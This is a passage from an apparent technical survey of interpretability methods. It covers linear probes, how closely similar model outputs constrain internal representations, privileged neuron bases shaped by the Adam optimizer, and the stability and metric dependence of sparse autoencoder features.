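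They offer two possible explanations. These models may satisfy the diversity condition, in which case the contributing subspace is the whole space and all parallelism is shared. Alternatively, the architecture or the training algorithm may favour models with small distortions. The first explanation is plausible for language models and requires no new mechanism. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) gives the second kind of explanation for a related puzzle, arguing that architectural constraints explain why linear probes succeed at all in deep nonlinear models.

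### Penalties on the weights

Even when an invertible matrix relates two models, their probes can differ because of how researchers train the probes. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting, most often a number λ times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is the squared length of the weight vector under the dot product, and function-preserving changes to a model can alter it.

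Suppose an analyst wants to detect fiction and has two labelled texts. The story about the French queen has embedding (2, 1) in the first small model and a target score of +1. A news report has embedding (0, 1) in that model and a target score of −1. The analyst fits weights without a constant term, minimising the sum of the squared errors plus the penalty. A third, unlabelled text has embedding (3, 5) in the first model and (3, 2) in the second.

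| Penalty λ | Weights, first model | Weights, second model | Score of third text, first model | Score of third text, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Without the penalty, the two probes are partners and agree on every text. With it, both still classify the labelled texts correctly, but only one classifies the third text as fiction. They differ because the partners (1, −1) and (0, −1) have squared lengths of 2 and 1, so the penalty is twice as large for the first as for the second.

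As the penalty grows, the weights shrink and their direction approaches the sum of the fiction texts' embeddings minus the sum of the other texts' embeddings. Here that difference is (2, 0) in the first model and (2, −2) in the second, so it transforms as a displacement does. The weights therefore gradually change from a readout to a displacement, and at intermediate penalties they are neither. The effect is small with many texts and a light penalty, because the data then almost determine the weights.

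Stopping training early can have a similar effect because, as Kornblith and colleagues note, the solution then depends on the scale of the inputs. Rotations are harmless with the usual penalty, because they don't change the sum of squared weights. But they matter if the analyst penalises the absolute values of the weights or first rescales every coordinate to the same variance, since both steps depend on the axes.

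An analyst could instead penalise the probe's average squared score on a large set of unlabelled texts. Partner probes give the same scores, so this penalty is invariant. But it amounts to using a different inner product that depends on the choice of texts. If the analyst uses only the labelled texts, the penalty in this example only shrinks all the weights by the same factor.

### More dimensions than texts

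Linear probes have the same problem as the similarity measures in Kornblith and colleagues' theorem when the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are texts. If the embeddings of the training texts are linearly independent, a probe can produce any list of scores for them. With 768 dimensions, it can fit any labelling of 768 such texts, including a random one, so perfect training accuracy is invariant but provides no information about the model.

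Accuracy on new texts is informative, but it stops being invariant when there are fewer training texts than dimensions, even without a penalty. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the training method determines which set the probe uses. Gradient descent on squared errors, starting from zero, ends at the solution with the smallest weights, as measured by the dot product. If the story is the only training text and its target is +1, the weights are (0.4, 0.2) in the first small model and (0.4, −0.2) in the second. The news report then scores 0.2 in the first model and −0.2 in the second.

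Penalising large weights makes similarity measures informative again, but they lose their invariance to invertible maps. Kornblith and colleagues analyse a version of canonical correlation with this penalty. Suitably normalised, it becomes centred kernel alignment, which lacks that invariance, as the penalty grows without limit.

Probes can also do well on new texts by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that researchers detect this with *control tasks*, which assign random labels to words. If a probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones may come from memorisation. This comparison has the same difficulties as above, because a penalty or a shortage of texts can make accuracy on both sets of labels depend on the coordinates.

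### Models that only nearly agree

All of these results about equivalent models assume exactly equal outputs. Marconato and colleagues observe that any two models that had learned the true distribution of text perfectly would be equivalent, which could explain why separately trained models share linear properties. They add that real models may fall short of this because they have a limited number of dimensions and because softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, even to texts that never occur.

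Researchers usually measure how far two models' probabilities differ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities, weighting each token by the probability that one of the models gives it. Nielsen and colleagues used this measure in their 2025 result, mentioned earlier, that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee nearly linearly related embeddings. Their construction swaps the unembeddings of some tokens and moves the embeddings of the texts that favour each token along with it.

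In an example model with only these four words, the unembeddings of king, queen, roi and reine lie at a distance of 10 from the origin, to the east, north, west and south respectively. Each text's embedding has length 1 and points towards its most likely next word, which gets 99.99% of the probability. A second model swaps the positions of queen and roi, along with the embeddings of the texts they are most likely to follow. The most likely words and their probabilities stay the same, and the KL divergence between the models is about 0.0005. The only changes are among words that have almost no probability in either model. For example, after a text where king is the most likely next word, the least likely word changes from roi to queen.

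The swap makes linear probes for language less accurate. In the original model, the texts that favour French words lie to the west and south, and a straight line separates them from the rest. After the swap, they lie to the north and south, the English ones lie to the east and west, and no straight line separates the two groups. If the four kinds of text are equally common, the best linear probe's accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

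In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the unembeddings from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings stayed at about 0.001 or less. The researchers also found that image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings can arrange classes differently across training runs. In one run, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. Because the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, this pair shows that equally good models can have different geometries, but it doesn't show that models with nearly identical outputs can.

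The same work introduces a stricter distance between distributions, based on how much the differences in log-probabilities vary, and proves that a small distance does limit how dissimilar the representations can be. The guarantee is weak, however, because in a model with 768 dimensions the bound excludes nothing unless the distance is below about 0.00065. The image classifiers were too far apart for it to apply. Results on small artificial tasks were more encouraging, with wider networks learning closer distributions and more similar representations.

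In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues obtained a simpler guarantee using the *logit distance*. To compute it, shift each model's logits so that they average zero for every text, add up the squared differences over all tokens, average over texts and take the square root. Unlike the KL divergence, it gives unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones. In the example with the swapped words it is 14.1. If D is the logit distance, m the number of dimensions, and μ the variance of the logits in the least variable of the m directions they occupy, then

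mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(mμ).

The guarantee becomes useless if the logits hardly vary in one of those directions, which nearly violates the diversity condition. By a related theorem, if a probe reproduces a property's probabilities exactly in one model, the error of the best probe in the other model is at most a constant times D². The constant is large if the probe relies on directions in which the unembeddings barely differ.

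If no probability falls below some floor τ, a small KL divergence also implies a small logit distance, but D² can still be up to 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. This matters because ordinary language model training reduces the KL divergence from the data, not the logit distance, and most tokens have a tiny probability after most texts.

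To test whether the choice of distance matters in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained student networks to imitate the outputs of a teacher network. In one experiment, the teacher learned to recognise 33 classes of birds and 33 attributes, such as crest colour. The students imitated only the teacher's class probabilities or logits. The researchers then trained linear probes for the attributes.

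| Network | Accuracy on classes | Probe accuracy on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |

The student trained on the KL divergence was slightly better than its teacher at recognising birds, but probes for the attributes did little better than chance (3%). This is strong evidence that a model can imitate another's predictions well without preserving what a probe can read. However, the experiments used images and artificial data, and the authors have not yet tested language models. They also acknowledge that other studies find linear similarity after ordinary training, so something besides similar outputs may be producing it.

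### Readable but unused

A probe can read a property that the model doesn't use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes how Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property by removing the direction that the probe reads and measuring the effect on the model's performance.

More recent experiments confirm that how accurately a probe can read information from a vector may not match how much that vector affects a model's predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors did not affect the predictions. Replacing the vectors in the middle layers did change the predictions, although probes could recover little about the count there. Low probe accuracy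 therefore does not prove that a vector is unimportant. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) draws the same distinction in transformers trained on sequences of brackets, a task whose correct mechanism researchers can compute explicitly.

The share of a representation's variance that a property accounts for is one possible measure of the property's importance. It is a useful description of a given set of weights, but it depends on the metric. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reversed the usual probe by reconstructing the internal vectors of speech models from known properties of the speech. In the top layers of one model, a probe could read phonetic features with reasonable accuracy, but these features accounted for a negligible share of the variance. Stretching the space along the phonetic directions would increase that share without making the features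 any easier for an unpenalised probe to read.

The direction of the probe's weights isn't a reliable guide to what the model uses either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a probe that distinguishes true from false statements. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal vectors as sums of learned directions called features, then removed different groups of features and observed the model's behaviour. The features most closely aligned with the probe's weights were not necessarily the ones the model used. When they also considered how the features activate, they identified substantially more of those that affected behaviour, but they still had to intervene on the features to confirm their role.

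## Does a single neuron stand for anything?

A researcher who labels a neuron "the one for song titles" has picked one number out of a long list. People use the word *neuron* for two different things, so what the label can mean depends on where the list comes from.

Some researchers use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the final embedding or of the *residual stream*, the vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Others use it to mean a unit inside a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP). The layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the feed-forward units.

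Mixing the coordinates of the residual stream need not change a model's outputs. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, and adjusting those matrices can compensate for the mixing. Normalisation layers limit the allowed mixings mostly to rotations. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotated the residual stream of trained language models to remove extreme values, which makes the numbers easier to store in four bits. The rotation itself left the outputs the same, even though each new coordinate was a blend of the old ones.

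### What a nonlinear function does to the axes

Feed-forward units don't allow this freedom. ReLU, the simplest common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a layer has two units, whose inputs are (2, 1) for one text and (2, 0) for another. ReLU changes neither. If we apply the running example's map, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x), just before the ReLU, the inputs become (2, −1) and (2, −2), and ReLU turns both into (2, 0). The two texts now give identical outputs, so no later matrix can restore the difference.

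Some changes do pass through ReLU. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, only changes their order. Tripling a unit's input triples its output, and dividing its outgoing weights by three compensates. The factor has to be positive, because ReLU keeps 2 but turns −2 into 0. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that if applying an invertible matrix before ReLU is equivalent to applying some other matrix after it, the first matrix only reorders the units and rescales them by positive factors. *Relative Representations* (2024) gives a similar restriction for GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2. Without any nonlinear function, every invertible matrix would pass through, as it does for the final embedding.

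The axes of a feed-forward layer are therefore a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the network's operations single out. Some claims about a unit are unaffected by the remaining changes. For example, positive rescaling doesn't alter which texts activate a unit most, so a list of those texts is well defined. But a claim that one unit is more active than another is not well defined, because we can rescale each unit separately. Llama models also multiply the output of each unit's nonlinear function by a second number computed from the residual stream. This means we can also reverse a unit's sign by negating that second number and the outgoing weights.

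Godfrey and colleagues checked the theorem on a small image classifier. They transformed the inputs to one nonlinear layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The classifier recovered much more of its accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

### Do the privileged axes carry more meaning?

A unit can have a special place in the network's arithmetic without corresponding to anything a person would recognise. In an early study, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most activated individual units in networks for recognising handwritten digits and photographs. They then did the same for random directions, which are random weighted sums of the units. In both cases, the images in each group had something in common, such as a rounded lower stroke. The researchers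 concluded that the units were no better than a random basis for inspecting what the network had learned.

They judged the groups by eye and did not count successes. People are good at finding something in common among ten images, so judging by eye makes the comparison lenient towards random directions.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgement with a fixed test. They assembled images in which people had marked the areas showing particular objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they found the areas where its activity was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the areas marked for each concept. They called the unit a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the combined area, and scored each layer by how many different concepts its units detected.

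They applied the test to 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, after training it to recognise scenes. A random rotation of the layer's output reduced the number of detected concepts by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could have undone it. The longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks tested.

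A 4% overlap is a weak match, so many of these detectors may be poor. But the threshold was the same before and after the rotation, so it can't explain why the original axes did so much better.

Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear function was responsible. They trained a version of the image classifier ResNet-50 without the ReLU that normally follows each block of layers, and also tested ConvNeXt, which has no nonlinear function there. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in the ordinary ResNet-50 but not in the modified one, and it increased the number in ConvNeXt. The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, which makes a drop harder to detect. The results are still good evidence that axes carry extra meaning where a nonlinear function acts on them, at least in image classifiers.

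### A meaning that changes with the texts

Researchers often label a neuron in a language model by reading the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the label can depend on which collection of texts the researchers use. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 of the language model BERT asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

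The researchers used about 625,000 sentences from four datasets to see how common this was. Two annotators looked at lists of ten sentences without knowing whether each list contained the most activating sentences or a random sample.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% |
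| At random | 29 | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how the sentences are arranged in the space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences in a dataset that lie furthest along any direction are therefore likely to come from one corner of its region and resemble each other, while another dataset has different sentences in its corner.

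Some of the patterns were real. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation in 23–30% of word–neuron pairs. In 5.9% of pairs, the frequency moved in the same direction in both the novels and one of the two Wikipedia datasets. That is about twice the share expected if the trends in the two datasets were unrelated.

These "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final vector, where no nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so it is unsurprising that random directions did just as well. We can learn little from the comparison about feed-forward units. The warning about datasets still applies to those units, because researchers often label them from their most activating texts too. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tried to avoid the problem by studying neurons that promote one particular next word and drawing the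 texts from a collection with many sources. The most activating texts came from at least two of these sources, but the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still appear to have a simple meaning if it was most active in only one kind of text.

### Why some coordinates of the residual stream stand out

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. No coordinate should stand out like this if they are all interchangeable. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In their model, with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values.

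They measured the effect with *kurtosis*, which is high when a few values in a list are much further from the average than the rest. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a model stored its features along random directions, each coordinate would be the sum of many small contributions, and the values would follow a bell curve. A list of 768 numbers, with one 20 and the rest split evenly between 1 and −1, has a kurtosis of about 90. A random rotation would spread the 20 over all the coordinates and bring the kurtosis down to about 3.

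The model's kurtosis was far above 3, so the researchers looked for something in the model or its training that favoured the axes. They replaced the normalisation layers with a version that treats all directions alike, but the extreme values remained. When they rotated the trained model, its loss barely changed, which suggests that rounding errors don't make the original axes necessary. They also trained a model with a different random rotation at every point where a layer read from the residual stream or wrote to it. It performed as well as the ordinary model, but its residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

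By elimination, they suspected Adam, the method most developers use to adjust a model's weights. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Adam divides each coordinate of that movement by a running average of its recent size, so that all weights move by roughly similar amounts. This makes the result depend on the axes. Suppose there are two weights and gradient descent would first move them in the direction (3, 1). Adam's first step evens out the coordinates and goes in the direction (1, 1). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient descent movement has coordinates (2.83, −1.41). Adam evens these out to (1, −1), which is the direction (1, 0) in the original axes. Gradient descent would go in the direction (3, 1) either way.

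Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, reports the same effect in transformers, where two models that differ only by a rotation start to diverge at Adam's first step. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains less well after a random rotation of all the weights, so it benefits from the usual axes.

Direct tests support the suspicion that Adam causes the extreme values. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with a form of gradient descent. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above that of a bell curve. With gradient descent, it stayed level with the bell curve's, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Caples and Neuhaus call the result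 conclusive, but they tested only one small model.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a broader set of tests on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. They also built a variant of Adam called OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's update in the rotated coordinates and rotates the update back. Some of their models used a modified softmax in the attention layers, which lets a position's attention weights add up to less than one. The usual softmax makes them add up to exactly one, so much of the weight goes to the first token when nothing in the text is relevant.

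| Training method | Softmax in attention | Learned scale in normalisation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Modified | One for all coordinates | 140 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Modified | One for all coordinates | 5.0 |
| Gradient descent | Modified | One for all coordinates | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | One for all coordinates | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | Usual | One for all coordinates | 323 |
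| OrthoAdam | Modified | One per coordinate | 381 |

The first four rows are strong evidence that Adam helps cause the extreme values, and OrthoAdam achieved its low kurtosis with almost no loss in prediction quality. But Adam isn't the whole explanation, because in the last two rows extreme values came back with the usual softmax or a separate scale for each coordinate. In a longer training run with OrthoAdam and the usual softmax, the remaining extreme values were mainly at the first token, where the kurtosis was 446, compared with 20 at the other tokens.

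Kaul and colleagues note that the same coordinates take extreme values whatever the text, and suggest that they are a side effect of training with no meaning of their own. So training can privilege an axis of the residual stream even though the finished model would work equally well in rotated axes. This is a reason to study how the coordinate arose, but not to label it.

### Circuits made of neurons

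Feed-forward units are more worth studying, and recent work suggests that they are more useful for explaining a model's behaviour than many researchers had assumed. A *circuit* is a set of model components that together account for some behaviour. Circuits with few components, called sparse circuits, are easier to study. Sparsity depends on the basis, because a random rotation spreads an effect that involves a single unit across nearly every coordinate.

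In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. In one task, the model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" can be followed by "does" but not "do". The researchers estimated how much each component contributed to the difference between the two verbs' logits and kept the highest-scoring components as the circuit. They then replaced the values of all the other components with averages and checked whether the difference remained. They also removed the circuit and checked that the difference disappeared.

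Earlier studies that compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features treated the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, which the layer adds to the residual stream, as the neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the units inside the layer and found circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each unit's contribution, they found that about 200 units reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. That circuit was roughly as sparse as those built from autoencoder features, which researchers had adopted partly because they thought neurons were unsuitable.

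Arora and colleagues attribute the hundredfold difference to the privileged basis inside the layer. That is plausible, but the layer also has more than three times as many units as its output has coordinates. Rotating the units' values and repeating the search would test their explanation more directly.

In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search found 257 units with high scores. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For five of the six groups, changing the units' activity changed the model's top answer. For most questions in a set of 50 like this one, changing a single unit in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

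These interventions are better evidence than lists of activating texts because they show that the units affect the answer, but they don't show that each unit stands for one concept. Another language model wrote the units' descriptions, which often don't match the group. One unit in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds mainly to words ending in "un". The researchers also chose the 23 units by hand and acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

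Units that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called *polysemantic*. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), they are one of the main reasons researchers came to prefer directions over individual neurons. A privileged axis settles which unit a claim is about, but that unit may still be polysemantic.

### The same function with different neurons

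A privileged axis doesn't guarantee that another model with the same outputs has a matching unit. Godfrey and colleagues' theorem covers matrices whose effect before a nonlinear function can be reproduced by a matrix after it, but two sets of weights can compute the same function without being related by such a matrix.

For example, suppose the last feed-forward layer of the first small model receives the vector (x, y) and has to output it unchanged as the text's embedding. (For simplicity, the layer's output replaces the residual stream here.) Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, four units can do this:

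ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y), ReLU(−y).

In that model, x is the log-ratio of "queen" to "king" and y is the log-ratio of "roi" to "king", so each unit tracks either gender or language. But another layer could use these four units instead:

ReLU(x + y), ReLU(−x − y), ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − x).

In the second version, the first two units together give x + y and the last two give x − y. Half the sum of these is x and half their difference is y, so both versions give the same output for every input. For the story about the French queen, with the vector (2, 1), the units' values are (2, 0, 1, 0) in the first version and (3, 0, 1, 0) in the second. The unit with the value 3 responds to a mixture of gender and language. No reordering or rescaling turns the units of one version into those of the other, so an analyst who found a clean gender neuron in the first version would not find one in the second.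 The gender neuron is therefore a fact about one set of weights, the narrowest of the three scopes a claim can have.

Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the same units recur across training runs. They trained pairs of small image classifiers from different random starting weights, then joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. When the connection could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy fell from about 91% by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer. The combined network lost almost no accuracy when the connection could be any linear map. Much of the difference between two training runs therefore lies in the order and scale of the units, but some of what one network stores in single units is spread over several units in the other.

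## Can sparse autoencoders supply the missing basis?

If neither the coordinates of the residual stream nor single feed-forward units reliably stand for concepts, researchers can look for better axes in the data. Suppose a model represents thousands of features, each as a direction, but only a few are active in any one text. There are endless ways to write the model's internal vectors as sums of directions. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find a set of directions that describes each vector with only a few of them. They call this set a *dictionary*, and it can contain many more directions than the space has dimensions.

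### The loss function

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the internal vectors of a finished language model. An encoder turns an internal vector v into a list of activations a, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the list:

a = σ(Ev + b) and v̂ = Da + c.

The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary directions, and each activation is the amount of one direction in the sum. A *feature* here means a dictionary direction together with its activations. Training also sets the matrix E and the constant vectors b and c. The function σ makes every activation zero or positive. In the form given by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, training minimises

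L = ‖v − v̂‖² + λS(a),

averaged over many texts. The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. S(a) is a penalty on lists with many active entries, and the number λ determines how much the penalty counts. The simplest choice of S(a) is the sum of the activations, called the L1 penalty. A popular alternative, TopK, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

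### What sparsity fixes

Without sparsity, the dictionary D would be as arbitrary as any other basis, because one could multiply the activations by an invertible matrix and D by its inverse without changing the reconstruction. Yao and colleagues note that a penalty on each activation leaves only the freedom to reorder the features and flip their signs.

Suppose every text in a collection favours either feminine words or French words, but not both. In the first small model, each embedding lies on the line through (1, 0) or the line through (0, 1). A dictionary with these two directions describes every text with one active entry. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) span the same plane, but every text would need both. In the second small model, the same texts lie on the lines through (1, −1) and (0, 1), so these are the directions that need only one active entry per text. The change of coordinates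 maps the original two directions to these, and finding them didn't require measuring an angle.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a general theorem. Suppose a dictionary D with m columns generates every vector in a dataset exactly, using at most k columns at a time. The theorem has two conditions:

- Every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent. Otherwise, two different lists with at most k active entries could give the same vector.
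- The data are varied enough. It suffices to draw k + 1 random vectors for each possible set of k active columns.

With probability one, any dictionary with m columns that reproduces the data with at most k active entries is then the same as D, except for the order and scale of its columns.

For k = 1, every vector lies on a line through one of the m columns, so the other dictionary must have a column on each of those m lines, which uses all of its columns. For larger k, the vectors that share the same active columns fill a k-dimensional subspace, which the other dictionary must also span with k of its columns. The intersections of these subspaces then identify single columns. For example, the plane of columns 1 and 2 meets the plane of columns 1 and 3 in the line through column 1.

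The theorem uses only equality, linear independence and the number of active entries, so it needs no inner product. If a function-preserving change multiplies every vector by A, the dictionary becomes AD and the activations stay the same.

Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers used a random matrix to reduce the dimension of small patches of photographs, then learned a dictionary from the compressed patches. The learned directions looked like noise, but the activations still matched those learned from the full patches. This is a reason to interpret a feature by the inputs that activate it rather than by the coordinates of its direction.

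### From the theorem to a trained autoencoder

The theorem's conditions are far from those in practice. For a dictionary of 16,384 directions with 64 active at a time, a size researchers have used for GPT-2, the theorem's guarantee requires over 10¹⁸⁰ vectors. A smaller dataset might still determine the dictionary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Trained autoencoders also don't reproduce their data exactly. The GPT-2 autoencoders of the size just mentioned leave about 11% of the variance unexplained. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) recounts a result that a TopK autoencoder's features would be unique, up to order and scale, if it had exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error.

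*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the theorem to noisy data. If the reconstruction errors are small enough, each recovered direction is wrong by at most a constant times the largest error. Both kinds of error are measured as Euclidean lengths, so the bound again depends on the inner product. A different inner product would change the constant, but the recovered dictionary would still become exact as the errors shrink to zero. The choice of inner product matters when the errors are as large as they are in language models.

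### How the metric changes the features

Changing coordinates by A turns the reconstruction error v − v̂ into A(v − v̂). Yao and colleagues point out that A preserves the squared length of every possible error only if it is a rotation or reflection. Any other change of coordinates can alter which dictionary has the lowest loss.

Suppose a dictionary has only one direction but must describe two texts, one favouring feminine words and the other French words. For simplicity, let the constant vector c be zero and leave out the sparsity penalty.

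| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the feminine text | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Embedding of the French text | (0, 2.5) | (0, 2.5) |
| Squared error with only the feminine direction | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Squared error with only the French direction | 4 | 8 |
| Feature learned | French | Feminine |

The two models give the same outputs, but the best dictionary for the first has a French feature and the best dictionary for the second has a feminine feature. A dictionary with two entries could include both, but a real dictionary always omits some features.

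The penalty depends on the metric too. As Leask and colleagues explain, training could make the L1 penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening the dictionary directions and shrinking the activations to match. Developers prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at one. An activation is then a length, and the feminine text's activation is 2 in the first model but 2.83 in the second. With λ = 4.5, the penalty sets any activation that would otherwise be below 2.25 to zero. The feminine feature therefore disappears in the first model, even if the dictionary has a direction for it, but remains in the second.

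The Euclidean loss weights errors of equal length equally, even though one might change the next word and the other have no effect. The loss is unchanged by rotations, which make up most of the function-preserving changes in the residual stream. That could be an argument for using it there, but it doesn't explain the equal weighting.

### Training on whitened vectors

In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) tested a different choice of coordinates. They used *whitening*, a linear map that removes correlations from the data and makes the variance equal in every direction. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 and 65,536 features on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with and without whitening, and scored them on a standard benchmark.

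| Average score | ReLU with L1 penalty | Same, whitened | TopK | Same, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of probes that read one feature | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Effect of removing features on the intended class only | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Whitening made single features more useful for probing in both ReLU and TopK autoencoders, but slightly worsened reconstruction. The last two scores improved for ReLU, but the differences for TopK were not statistically significant.

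The results show that a linear change of coordinates affects how useful the features are, but not how many features changed, because Sarawatula and Klindt compared scores rather than dictionaries. The researchers also converted the reconstructions back to the original coordinates before measuring the error, so they changed only some of the ways the metric can affect the result.

Whitening everything, including the error, would remove the dependence on the original coordinates. Any two sets of vectors related by an invertible map differ only by a rotation or reflection after whitening, and the loss is the same for both. In the example above, whitening without subtracting the average would make the two texts' vectors perpendicular and equally long in both models. But the result would depend on the collection of texts used to compute the variances. Whitening would also give directions that contain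 mostly noise the same weight as any other, which Sarawatula and Klindt suggest may explain the drop in reconstruction quality. They also mention replacing the reconstruction error with the language model's own prediction loss, which function-preserving changes would not affect because it depends only on outputs, but they haven't tried this.

### Different seeds, different features

Even with the metric fixed, two training runs can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched features between the two runs and counted a match as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The runs shared 42% of about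 32,000 features in a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% of 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B.

When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features were still clearly interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local minima where training can stop.

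The count of shared features depends on the metric. The displacements (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71 in the first small model, which just passes the test. In the second, they become (0, 1) and (1, 0), which have a cosine of 0 and fail it. Comparing features by when they are active would avoid this problem. Leask and colleagues found that the two kinds of comparison agreed well for GPT-2 features with cosines above 0.5, so the cosine test is probably not badly misleading for those weights.

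Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more encouraging results. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared across runs, comparing only decoder directions. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8%.

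Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words.

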